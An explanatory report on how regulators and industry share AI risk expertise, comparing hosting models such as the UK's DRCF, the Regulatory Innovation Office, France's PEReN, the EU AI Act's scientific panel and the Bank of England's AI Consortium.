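# Shared AI risk expertise for regulators and industry: risk mapping, regulatory gap analysis and horizon scanning

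## Why regulators and companies pool expertise on AI risk

Most artificial intelligence falls under regulators that governments set up for other purposes. A medicines agency judges the AI in a medical device, a financial regulator judges the AI used in a loan decision, and a data protection authority looks at the personal data in both. Few of these regulators employ many people who understand how AI systems work, while the companies that build and run the systems know a good deal about how they behave and fail. Some regulators have responded by sharing specialists with one another and working with companies on AI risks. What regulators share is usually called common capacity, meaning staff, knowledge, data and tools that several of them hold jointly instead of each building its own. They can use it to map AI risks, identify those that existing rules don't cover, and scan for emerging ones.

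### One system, several regulators

Britain deliberately chose to regulate AI by sector. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this position to 2018, when the plan was for existing regulators to govern AI where companies use it and for nobody to regulate the underlying technology directly. The government's National AI Strategy of 2021 kept this approach. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, explained the reasoning to a UK parliamentary committee. Ostmann argued that existing law already applies to AI, even where its drafters never had AI in mind, and that existing regulators may be best placed to see what new measures their sectors need.

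The 2021 strategy also admitted that regulators might take inconsistent or contradictory approaches, and that overlapping mandates might burden companies unnecessarily. Some regulators had already begun to coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in 2020. It brings together the regulators for communications (Ofcom), competition (the Competition and Markets Authority, CMA), data protection (the Information Commissioner's Office, ICO) and financial conduct (the Financial Conduct Authority, FCA).

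Regulators' responsibilities often overlap when companies use AI. Suppose a bank buys access to an American developer's language model to sort loan applications. The FCA has to ask whether customers are treated fairly, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks, has to ask what happens if the developer's service goes down. The ICO needs to know whether the bank may lawfully feed applicants' data to the model, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission needs to know whether the results discriminate. The answers all depend on the same technical facts about the model. Without some form of sharing, four teams have to establish those facts separately or, more likely, some of them never do.

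The difficulty also arises outside Britain. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper on regulatory sandboxes, says that most AI applications fall under several regulatory domains. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time and on agreed terms. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes, but a company that joins one is still subject to the authorities for data protection, equality, consumer protection and competition. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) concludes that whoever runs the sandbox must therefore know enough about the other regulators' areas to notice when a case involves them.

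### Why public bodies lack AI specialists

Low pay and hiring procedures help explain why regulators lack AI expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, where uncompetitive pay keeps agencies from recruiting and retaining specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts how slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance staff nationalities have left posts open, some of them senior, at the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. The national authorities face similar obstacles, and in some member states they have no technical expertise in assessing AI.

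Even an office with approved posts may fail to fill them. In 2022, the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, that office had filled three of its ten positions, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Although the office is an internal overseer rather than a regulator, it recruits from the same small pool of people as regulators do.

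The broadest recent figures come from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Among the regulators, 48% said a lack of training held back their own use of AI, and 47% cited a lack of talent. Advanced use of AI was twice as common among the financial firms (40%) as among the regulators (20%).

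The figures on overseeing AI are no better than those on using it. They matter separately because a supervisor might oversee AI competently without using much of it. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on how far firms in their sector had adopted AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Most regulators also reported constraints in monitoring firms' AI, chiefly their own limited expertise or resources, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. It is hard to say how far this applies to other sectors. Financial regulators in rich countries tend to be better funded than most, which suggests that the average regulator is worse off. But 79 of the 130 authorities work in emerging and developing economies, and those were well behind the rest in using AI.

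### The Turing study of 2022

The fullest early study of pooling as an answer to this shortage came from Britain. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to find out how ready regulators were for AI and whether they wanted common capacity. A working group of regulators, convened by the ICO, advised throughout. The resulting report, *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT, so its findings describe regulators before most of them had encountered a general-purpose chatbot.

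The researchers had meant to build a survey to track the AI readiness of every regulator in the country. According to a detailed account of the study by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they found no complete list of British regulators and had to compile one. It ranged from the Bank of England and the Civil Aviation Authority to the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses. They then interviewed staff in depth at large, medium and small regulators and piloted the survey tool. The evidence is therefore self-reported. Staff who hope for a bigger budget have some reason to describe their organisation as unready, but the later figures from other countries make it unlikely that they invented the problem.

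The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* sorts regulators' shortcomings into three levels: the system of regulators as a whole, the single organisation, and individual staff. Interviewees from regulators of all sizes reported gaps at all three levels, most often the organisational one. The researchers described the organisational gap as a lack of "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in new knowledge about AI, fit it into existing practice and share it. Interviewees mostly blamed this on a lack of strong senior leadership.

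A regulator with little absorptive capacity gains little from hiring one machine-learning expert, which is an argument for a larger shared team. But it may also gain little from that team's advice if none of its own staff can act on it.

The obstacles that regulators had in common were:

- limited knowledge and skills
- too little coordination between regulators
- weak leadership and management of changes in organisation and attitude
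- scarce resources

Interviewees also wanted a shared vocabulary. One complained that "people are talking about the same thing but in different ways". Interviewees thought it would be useful to map how AI is used across regulators' remits, the risks in each sector and any gaps in regulation.

They agreed that a single AI regulator for the whole economy was the wrong answer. Nor did they think the existing forums sufficient, since these met only some of the needs, covered only part of the landscape and lacked secure funding. Aitken and colleagues therefore proposed a new body, the AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub (ARCCH), which regulators would join voluntarily and which an independent research institution would host. It was to have eight functions:

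1. bring regulators together to work on important AI questions, and give them incentives to do so
2. build up current knowledge of how regulated companies use AI
3. carry out risk mapping, regulatory gap analysis and horizon scanning
4. offer ideas on regulatory solutions and innovations
5. develop prototypes and shared AI tools for regulators
6. provide training
7. build up staff and technical resources and help regulators share them
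8. give regulators a point of contact with industry, civil society and others

The fifth function reflects the study's scope, which covered both the regulation of AI and regulators' own use of AI, on the view that regulators learn about each by doing the other. Gilbert + Tobin thought the whole proposal "modestly incremental" compared with its diagnosis of the problem. An earlier plan for Australia from the Australian National University went further by giving government departments and the cabinet a formal role, because some consequences of AI are too political for regulators to settle.

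### What became of the hub

Nobody appears to have set up ARCCH as proposed. In February 2024, Thomas and Krook, two Turing Institute staff members, described the 2022 study's influence in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*. The study had informed the government's approach, the 2023 white paper on AI regulation had cited it, and colleagues were turning it into a self-assessment tool for regulators. They did not mention the hub, which would be strange if it existed or was in preparation. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* as "Inactive – initiative complete".

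Parts of the proposal survive elsewhere. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* is probably the tool that Thomas and Krook announced. Regulators can use it to get a quick summary of their capability or to review their work by stage or by activity. In 2024, the government also announced £10 million for regulators to develop research and practical tools. Thomas and Krook welcomed the money but judged it too little for the needs of the whole system. The trade association techUK argued that, if money stayed short, government should at least encourage regulators to pool experts and computing power.

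The DRCF (2026) has come closest to doing so. In April 2026 it relaunched a group in which its members share experience of auditing regulated firms' AI systems, and outside experts now join as guests. Its member regulators have also given their staff AI productivity tools, which the DRCF says is partly to build confidence and skill.

Government has meanwhile kept addressing regulators one at a time. The UK government (2024) asked key regulators to analyse the AI risks in their sectors and compare their current capability with what they needed. In January 2026 two ministries wrote to 19 regulators, asking each for a plan and a yearly progress report, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026). In its template letter, the UK government suggests guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, and approval procedures that can handle products that their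 makers update after approval. ORR (2026), the regulator for railways and major roads, published its plan in May. Only three of the 19 (the ICO, the CMA and the FCA) belong to the DRCF, so most of the regulators now writing AI plans are outside the best-developed pool of expertise.

### Mapping, gap analysis and scanning

The hub's third function combined three activities that regulators can also carry out without a hub. In shared risk mapping, several organisations jointly list, classify and rate AI risks using one scheme. They need a risk taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for sorting the risks. Otherwise the FCA might file a fault in the bank's lending model under unfair treatment while the ICO files it under inaccurate data, and neither would notice that they had found the same fault. The results can go into a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk a rating, an owner and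 the measures against it. A joint map can also reveal risks that look small to any single organisation. In the Cambridge survey, the three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the financial industry. A bank that assesses only its own contract will miss the risk that the failure of one of those providers could cause many banks to fail at once.

A regulatory gap is a risk that no rule covers, or that a rule covers but no regulator has the remit, powers or means to act on. In regulatory gap analysis, analysts look for these gaps by systematically comparing risks with rules and regulators' powers. For example, discrimination law covers biased lending, but if no regulator has anyone who can test a bank's model for bias, the risk still counts as a gap. Some gaps therefore require new legislation, while others require only a person with the right skills, whom several regulators might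 share.

Horizon scanning means repeatedly searching for early signs of developments that may matter later, and judging which of them deserve action. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, show why the search has to be repeated. Regulators were hardly concerned about them in 2022, but by the time of the Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms were at least piloting them.

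The three activities depend on one another. The risk map lists what could go wrong, and analysts check each entry to find which risks are not covered. Without the map, they would compare the rules only with the risks they happened to think of. Horizon scanning keeps both the map and the gap analysis up to date, since a new kind of system adds entries to the map, a new law can close a gap, and a lost budget can open one.

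### What each side knows

Risk mapping, regulatory gap analysis and horizon scanning do not work well if regulators rely only on their own knowledge. A company knows which model its product uses, what data went into it, which tests it failed before release and how often staff override it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance observes that regulators often do not know even what firms use AI for. But a regulator can compare failures across competitors who would never show them to each other, hears from people who complain, and knows the law. According to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, developers may be unable to assess their own systems beyond immediate performance figures, and they find many legal requirements hard to interpret.

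Regulators and companies also worry about different risks. In the Cambridge survey, 59% of regulators counted cyber and operational resilience among the top risks, compared with 32% of the vendors who sell AI to financial firms. For dependence on critical outside suppliers, the figures were 43% and 23%. But 60% of traditional financial institutions worried about the loss of human oversight, compared with 42% of regulators. Either group working alone would probably have drawn up an unbalanced risk map. Von Knebel warns that regulators who cannot check what companies tell them become dependent on the firms they oversee. This is a reason for regulators to pool expertise among themselves as well as with industry.

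Some knowledge is missing on both sides, and someone would have to gather it before it could be pooled. Half of the regulators in the survey ranked algorithmic bias among the top five risks of AI in finance, but 65% of the firms that answered did not monitor their models for bias, and only 5% of the authorities collected data on it.

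## Who hosts and staffs a shared pool of expertise

Experts who serve several regulators need someone to employ them, pay them and decide whose questions they answer first. The Turing researchers wanted a research institute to do this. Britain already had a forum run by regulators and later added a government unit. France has a technical body inside the state, and European Union law provides for a pool of experts.

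| Form | Example | Who pays | Who employs the experts | How a regulator gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | ARCCH (UK, proposed) | Mainly government | The institute | Joins voluntarily |
| Forum of regulators | DRCF (UK) | Its members, with some government grants | Its members | Takes part as a member |
| Government unit | Regulatory Innovation Office (UK) | Government | A ministry | Applies for a grant, or works with the unit on a particular obstacle |
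| State technical body | PEReN (France) | Government | The state | Brings it a technical question |
| Statutory pool | Scientific panel (EU) | The EU, and member states where fees apply | Their usual employers; the European Commission selects them | A national authority calls on the experts |

### A research institute

The regulators the Turing researchers interviewed liked the idea of an academic host because they saw universities and institutes as a "safe space" for open discussion, according to Gilbert + Tobin. A regulator might be more willing to admit there that it doesn't understand a product it has to judge than to tell the ministry that sets its budget or a company it may later fine.

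The Alan Turing Institute said the proposal would work only if regulators had strong incentives to join and small regulators benefited as much as large ones. It also said the host should be politically independent, well established and expert in both the technical and non-technical sides of AI. The Institute itself comes close to fitting this description, so it stood to gain from its advice. The advice may still be right, but the interviewees' preference for a neutral host is better evidence for it than the researchers' conclusion that no other arrangement would meet all the interviewees' concerns.

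The researchers expected government to fund the hub and regulators to commit resources to working with it, so a host that was independent in its research would still have depended on ministers for its budget. The hub would also have had no power to make regulators follow its advice or companies share information.

### A forum run by the regulators

The DRCF doesn't need to find a host because it barely exists as a separate organisation. Its *Call for Views*, a 2025 request for opinions on AI agents, describes the forum as "not a standalone legal entity" and gives an Ofcom email address for replies. Without legal personality, the forum can't sign employment contracts, so the people who work on its projects stay on a member's payroll. Each regulator also keeps its own powers and answers for its own decisions.

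The members mostly share practical experience with one another. The DRCF (2026) reports that they held six sessions over a year to compare how they use generative AI. The CMA has built an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would and looks for drip pricing, where a seller adds compulsory fees one by one on the way to the checkout. This work helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred more. The FCA ran a short trial on a related problem, websites that make it needlessly hard to cancel a service or understand its terms. It found that language models could carry out many checks quickly but sometimes misread the pages, so people still had to verify the results. Each regulator can learn from the other's mistakes with little effort. The DRCF also says that sharing saves its members resources, but it doesn't say how much.

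The forum's membership limits it. *AI requires multiple regulators with right resources, UK forum chief says* (Hersey, 2024) reports that its chief executive, Kate Jones, told a conference in December 2024 that it wasn't looking for new members. Jones wanted government to make sure that regulators had "the resources and the skills". The DRCF offers to discuss its lessons with other regulators, but that gives them much less than joining the sessions where members examine one another's tools. Regulators outside the forum are also generally smaller and worse equipped than its four members.

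Joint work is slow to organise even among the DRCF's four members. When they ran a pilot service giving companies joint advice, they had to cope with different procedures for signing off an answer. According to the law firm Freshfields, they learned to share drafts earlier, which brought disagreements to light sooner. A forum of 19 regulators would presumably find joint work harder. That may be a good reason for the DRCF to stay small, but it means another body has to serve the other regulators.

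### A unit inside government

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) serves a much wider group. The British government set it up in October 2024 inside the science and technology ministry, DSIT, to make sure regulation helps new technology instead of obstructing it. RIO says it worked with more than 40 regulators and over 150 businesses in its first year (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025). Its four priorities were space, drones and other autonomous technology, engineering biology, and AI in healthcare.

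The RIO can give regulators money or help them with particular obstacles. It runs the AI Capability Fund, which pays for regulators' AI projects, and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which pays for wider experiments. It also brings departments and regulators together when their rules conflict. For example, companies that wanted to treat crops from drones needed permission from the aviation regulator to fly and from the health and safety regulator to apply pesticide. After the RIO took up the matter, the health and safety regulator allowed experimental use of drones to spread slug pellets. This coordination is useful, but it doesn't give regulators AI specialists they can borrow.

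The Turing interviewees had ruled out a coordinating or resource unit in government because it might threaten regulators' independence. The RIO responds that it leaves regulators' decisions independent while offering advice, encouragement and money. This argument has some merit, because governments already appoint the heads of many regulators and approve their budgets, so a grant for a software project adds little to their influence.

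But the RIO also takes a view on how cautious regulators should be. Its first annual report lists "risk aversion" among the problems it wants to solve, and praises the Civil Aviation Authority for approving a complex drone trial over London despite the risk of complaints and appeals. The approval may well have been right, but a regulator that relies on the RIO for its AI funding would have some reason to approve the next trial too, and to keep quiet about findings that would slow a product down. The interviewees' objection is strongest here, because it applies more to a unit with a mission to speed up approvals than to one that only supplies technicians.

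Government units also tend not to keep the form ministers give them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, notes that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was meant to become independent of government but never did. In the paper's view, this made the centre less effective.

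### A technical body that serves many regulators

PEReN, a French centre of expertise in digital regulation, comes closest to a pool of technicians on call. The state created it in 2020 and attached it to the economy ministry. Gilbert + Tobin note that it supplies regulators with data science for overseeing digital platforms. In 2022 it worked with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on a prototype that checks a website visitor's age without revealing who the visitor is. The CNIL got working software it could show others without recruiting a team to build it.

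The Turing report presented PEReN as an example to follow, even though PEReN is a government service and the interviewees had rejected a government unit. They probably objected to officials coordinating regulators, whereas PEReN does technical work and leaves the legal decision to the regulator. One weakness of this arrangement is that a small central team has to choose between requests. If two authorities both need a recommendation algorithm examined in the same month, one has to wait, and the state that pays the team can influence which one.

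Britain has a far larger technical body in the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most advanced models. The Tony Blair Institute suggested in 2024 that regulators could share AISI's testing tools and what it learns from developers. AISI could also map risks, scan the horizon and share staff with them. It would need a legal mandate to pass information to sector regulators, with protection for trade secrets. The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should not become a regulator itself, because developers might then cooperate less freely.

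This plan is attractive because AISI already has the specialists. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Its work would meet only part of the need, however. An AISI test may show that a language model gives dangerous answers about chemistry, but the FCA can't use that test to judge whether one bank's lending system treats applicants fairly. That depends on the bank's data, its instructions to the model and how its staff use the results.

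### The European Union's pool of experts

The EU has gone furthest in giving authorities a right to ask for help. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts, who must have current expertise in AI and be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The panel mainly supports the Commission's AI Office. It advises the office on general-purpose models, helps it develop ways of evaluating them, and can alert it to a model that may pose a risk across the Union.

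Article 69 lets member states call on the panel's experts when they enforce the Act. Under the text adopted in 2024, states may have to pay fees for this. The Commission sets the amounts in its detailed rules, which must take account of every state's need for effective access. The Commission adopted rules for the panel in March 2025 and advertised that summer for up to 60 experts.

Fees are a sensible way to discourage trivial requests, but they may also deter the authorities that need help most. A national authority with no technical staff often has a small budget, and it may struggle to write a precise question or judge the answer. The panel's members also have other jobs. They can review a test or give an opinion, but an investigation that needs someone on site for six months requires employees. And because the AI Office and 27 member states draw on the same people, the right to call on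 an expert is useful only when that expert has time.

### The case against a single AI regulator

Instead of sharing expertise, a country could put all its AI specialists into one new regulator. The Turing interviewees all opposed this. But they worked for existing regulators, which would have lost powers and perhaps staff to the new one, so the case against a single regulator needs more support than their agreement.

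The main argument for relying on existing regulators is that the effects of AI depend on where people use it, and these regulators know their industries. This reasoning underlies Britain's sector approach, and the Tony Blair Institute shares it. An AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and railways, or call in the sector regulators, which would recreate the coordination problem. Jones drew a similar conclusion from the spread of AI throughout society.

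There is also an economic argument against a central AI regulator. Canterbury Christ Church University describes an analysis which estimated that one would cost Britain £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to sector rules would. The estimate doesn't include the harm a central regulator might prevent, so it isn't enough to decide whether one would be worth having.

The best reply to this objection is that some risks belong to no sector. The interviewees themselves complained that people too often treat AI risks separately and so overlook how they affect whole systems. Some uses also have no regulator, such as educational technology, an example given by the Tony Blair Institute. For the most advanced models, Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would oversee development and leave most uses to the existing bodies. The interviewees' objection hardly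 applies to this proposal, because no existing regulator supervises how companies train such models. The case against one regulator for every use of AI is strong, but it doesn't rule out a specialised one for frontier development.

### Secondments, training and shared tools

Whoever hosts the pool, its experts have to be available to the regulators that need them. Suppose 19 regulators each need someone to test machine-learning models for ten weeks a year. If they recruit separately, they have to hire 19 testers and find them other work for the rest of the year. Together they need 190 weeks of testing, which four or five full-time people could do. The pool would need more people if all the regulators needed help at once, as they might after a widely used model failed.

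A secondment is the simplest way to move an expert between organisations. The home organisation usually keeps the employment contract, the host directs the work, and the two agree who pays the salary. The expert learns how the host's sector works and takes that knowledge home. But the home organisation loses a scarce specialist for the duration, and a regulator with no specialists has nobody to offer in exchange. When the posting ends, the host may again lack the expertise unless its own staff worked alongside the expert and can repeat the tests.

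A shared hub that paid ordinary public salaries would struggle to recruit specialists, just as individual regulators do.

AISI shows that a government can recruit AI experts when it makes a special effort. DSIT set up a dedicated recruitment team, with staff from companies such as X and Google DeepMind, and AISI hired people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It would make little sense for 19 regulators each to build such a team, which is an argument for a central employer. It is uncertain whether a shared pool could recruit as well. AISI can offer early access to the most advanced models, and a pool whose staff work on hospital software and train timetables may attract fewer of the same candidates.

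Training is cheaper and reaches more people. Gilbert + Tobin report that the Turing researchers wanted training for everyone from senior leaders down, covering the social and ethical effects of AI as well as the technology. DRCF members have so far concentrated on generative AI in their own offices. They teach staff about its errors and biases, agree on terms, and keep shared collections of prompts that have worked well with language models.

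Several DRCF members have built evaluation frameworks for their own AI tools, and some of this experience carries over to supervision. Staff write test questions, collect the relevant documents and prepare reference answers. They compare the model's output with those answers on criteria such as accuracy, and the model passes if it meets a threshold set in advance. Someone who has done this for an AI office assistant is better prepared to ask a bank how it tested its customer chatbot. Preparing the questions and reference answers takes a lot of time, so regulators would benefit from sharing them where their work overlaps.

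Regulators are also building similar tools separately, outside the forum. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) describes WAISI, an assistant the rail regulator has made that finds overlooked evidence in large internal datasets and shows its working so that staff can check the sources. One DRCF member has built a system that answers questions from an index of approved internal documents. The two tools may differ in ways that matter, but this looks like the kind of duplication that shared capacity is meant to prevent.

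### What the money has bought

The £10 million that the British government promised regulators in 2024 was small relative to its other spending on AI expertise. The Tony Blair Institute compared it with the £400 million then allocated to AISI until the end of the decade. The proportions were roughly the same later, when AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review and the RIO's AI Capability Fund had up to £3.6 million for regulators. These sums cover different periods, so the comparison is only approximate. £3.6 million divided equally among 19 regulators would give each about £190,000, enough to employ a few specialists for a year.

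The government divided the fund unequally. The largest published award, £800,000, was more than a fifth of the fund and went to the DRCF in September 2025 for a digital library where companies can find the rules of all four members in one place (DRCF, 2025). The library should save companies some searching and may expose contradictions between the regulators' guidance, but it doesn't give any regulator a new specialist.

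Much of the remaining money has gone into regulators' own use of AI. The Regulatory Innovation Office lists a tool to help the energy regulator process up to £30 billion of infrastructure funding and another to analyse air accident reports. Other awards have more to do with overseeing AI. The nuclear regulator is running a sandbox for AI in nuclear installations, and the ICO is preparing real-world tests of data protection technology. Regulators may learn something about supervising AI by using it, as the Turing study argued, but funding mainly faster paperwork is an indirect way to learn how a company's model fails.

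### Plans from 19 regulators

In January 2026, the government wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable safe AI-powered innovation, instead of offering a grant. The letter from the technology and business secretaries, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), set a May deadline. The ministers suggested issuing guidance, adopting suitable approval procedures, releasing anonymised or artificial data for AI development, and creating sandboxes where uncertainty about the rules was holding a product back. The yearly reports were to include actions, outcomes, "transparent metrics" and lessons learned.

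The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the government had by then met 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI action plan, but only half of those on regulation.

In April 2024, 12 regulators published AI strategies in response to a similar request from the previous government, according to techUK. That request was about risks and capability, while the new one was about how each regulator would help AI-driven growth, on the reasoning that people will adopt AI only if they trust it to be safe. Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were among those asked in 2024, but neither is among the 19 recipients that DSIT and DBT named. The letter offered no money and did not mention sharing experts.

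At least four of the 19 have answered in public:

- **The Prudential Regulation Authority** replied jointly with the Bank of England on 1 April, in a letter from Breeden and Woods (2026). A 2022 survey had found that financial firms saw no particular regulatory barriers to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. Firms worried more about differences between countries and about models and data from outside suppliers. The authority will raise AI in its supervisory talks with firms.
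- **The Civil Aviation Authority** made enabling AI in aerospace a strategic priority for 2026/27. The Civil Aviation Authority is building on a strategy it had already published in December 2024.
- **The ICO** replied on 29 May. The ICO (2026) reported progress on its 2025 strategy for AI and biometric technology and set out its work for the next 12 months.
- **The Office of Rail and Road** published its plan on the same day, with six actions and a target date for each.

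The railway plan sets deadlines that an outsider can check: the Office of Rail and Road promised a digital safety strategy by September 2026, updated guidance on how safety law applies to AI by December, and a report on sandboxes by March 2027. One reason it gives for new guidance is that a review found low industry awareness of existing standards and guidance. Its knowledge of AI in use comes largely from trials run by GBRX, the railway's technology body, and research by the Rail Safety and Standards Board. The railways therefore have a pool of sorts, organised around the industry. None of the plan's six actions commits the regulator to sharing specialists with regulators in other sectors, even though medicine and aviation face much the same problems, such as testing a model that its maker keeps updating.

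### What the new government has kept

The ministries that signed the letter no longer exist in that form. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT in his first week. The UK government (2026) said it wanted to put science and technology where they could directly affect the economy and public services. MLex (2026) reported that responsibility for AI policy and AISI moved to the centre of government, which also gained an AI taskforce. The business ministry took on science, innovation and AI adoption. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that oversight of Ofcom went entirely to the culture ministry, and quotes a consultant who expected people in technology policy to have to speak with three times as many officials as before.

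For regulators, this is an argument against relying on a government unit as host. When the Campaign for Science and Engineering published *What does the new Government mean for R&D?* just after the announcement, it was still waiting to learn where individual parts of DSIT would go. Any regulator halfway through a project with the RIO had to wait too. An institute or a forum would have been less exposed to the reorganisation, though losing a grant could have hurt either.

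The new government has kept AISI. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends cabinet, praised its "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" and gave it a leading part in work on technical standards. In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833, at first only four for thousands of mills. He argued from this that laws need expert institutions behind them. His argument applies at least as well to the sector regulators, whose first annual AI reports should follow in 2027 and will go to ministers who did not request them.

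The DRCF has carried on through the change. In October 2026 its members issued a joint statement that existing law applies to AI agents. According to Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*, they followed it in November with an open letter telling companies that launch personal AI agents to talk to regulators early. Loosemore, who helped found the government's digital service, contrasted this with the government, where he knew of nobody senior who had yet published a position on how such agents may use public services. The regulators also complained in their letter that, although some companies had come forward early, engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

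## How companies take part, and the risk of capture

The DRCF has complained that companies don't always come forward early or openly. They have reason to hold back, because a regulator they tell about a problem may later fine them, and any competitors in the room will hear about it too. Regulators still need the information, and some of the best-documented attempts to get it come from finance, where Britain, the United States and Singapore have each brought firms together with officials to work on AI risks.

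### What companies can give, and why they hesitate

The Bank of England and the FCA convened the AI Consortium in May 2025. At its first meeting, members suggested sharing real uses of AI and examples of good and bad practice, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025). Lists of uses help a regulator decide where to look, but failures and test results are more useful because they reveal specific faults. Suppose a bank finds before launch that its complaints chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline for going to the ombudsman. Other banks that built chatbots on the same model may well have the same fault, but only the first bank knows to check for it.

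Companies also contribute staff time. In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium membership call for interest*, the Bank of England asked members, who receive no pay, to attend four meetings a year, prepare for each one and join extra workshops as needed. This gives a regulator with few specialists a cheap way to hear from people who run AI systems every day.

The bank with the faulty chatbot has reasons to keep quiet. Its testing methods may be a trade secret, and the details of a weakness could help an attacker. A customer suing the bank might use a written account of the fault to prove that the bank knew about it. Competition law also limits what rivals can discuss. Banks can usually talk about how a model fails, but they may be coordinating unlawfully if they compare what they pay a supplier or agree which of its terms to refuse.

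To reduce these worries, many organisers use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule protects a company from embarrassment better than from liability, since a court can still order the company to hand over its documents. Organisers can also publish minutes so that people outside the room, including competitors who weren't invited, can see what the group discussed.

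The most valuable promise to a company is that officials who hear about a failure won't pass it to the colleagues who investigate and fine. This promise also restricts the regulator most, because an official might learn that a lender's model is turning away eligible applicants and be unable to do anything about it. Regulators would therefore want exceptions for serious harm, but each exception gives companies another reason to disclose less.

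### The Bank of England's AI Consortium

The consortium aims to identify how financial firms use or could use AI, to discuss the benefits and risks, and to inform the two regulators' approach. The Bank sought about 30 members, with applications due in November 2024. It invited applications from banks, insurers, technology companies, trade bodies, universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations.

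The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* names 26 members. Twenty work for companies, including HSBC, Goldman Sachs, Mastercard, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Three come from universities or the Alan Turing Institute, and one from techUK. The other two are independent, but both were at financial firms (Revolut and Schroders) when the consortium began. Nobody on the list represents a consumer group or other civil society organisation. Other public bodies, including the ICO, Ofcom and the Treasury, have sent observers.

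Under the Bank of England's terms of reference, members serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to represent their part of the industry, not their employer. They must declare conflicts of interest to the chairs, keep confidential information secret and comply with competition law. The consortium has no decision-making power, and neither regulator has to act on what it hears. The terms include no commitment to keep members' remarks from enforcement staff. They designate the FCA's executive director of supervision, policy and competition as one of the two chairs, although a different FCA director now holds the seat.

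Members choose the subjects for detailed work. A member proposes a topic, the chairs check that it is relevant and feasible, and if the other members agree, the proposer leads a small group on it for three to six months. In October 2025, four such groups gave their first progress reports.

**Concentration risk.** This group studied the financial industry's dependence on a few AI suppliers. Members said suppliers often change their models at short notice, which leaves firms little control over systems they have already tested. The group also surveyed its own professional network. The results suggested that firms rely heavily on supplier-hosted AI and have few alternatives, particularly for models and computing power. A survey of contacts can't show how common this dependence is, but the finding agrees with the Cambridge figures on cloud providers.

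**Edge cases.** These are new, high-value uses of AI that ordinary risk controls don't fit well. The group found that quite different systems failed in similar ways, and it proposed four steps for handling a failure:

1. identify the type of failure
2. detect it from signals that staff can observe
3. establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it
4. apply controls chosen in advance to contain it

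If an AI agent began paying invoices twice, a firm might spot the matching amounts, check the log of the agent's instructions and actions, and suspend its access to the payment system. It is harder to decide beforehand which records to keep and who may suspend the agent.

Members of the explainability group found that people used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. They settled on a definition based on outcomes, namely whether someone can understand how a system reaches decisions and whether it behaves as intended. They recommended testing the whole system as well as each part, because a supplier may update one model without changing the rest of the system.

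**Contagion.** The fourth group asked how AI might spread trouble from one firm to another. It distinguished fast contagion, such as an outage at a shared supplier that disrupts many firms within minutes, from slow contagion, in which similar models make the same mistake at many firms. Slow contagion may go unnoticed until someone compares the firms. The group concluded that supervisors should ask whether each firm uses AI safely and also whether the financial system as a whole can observe, test and contain AI behaviour.

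According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members questioned in February 2026 whether AI posed risks to markets beyond those of ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI is less predictable and operates on a larger scale. Some members also doubted the value of kill switches, because shutting down one system might block payments across the financial system.

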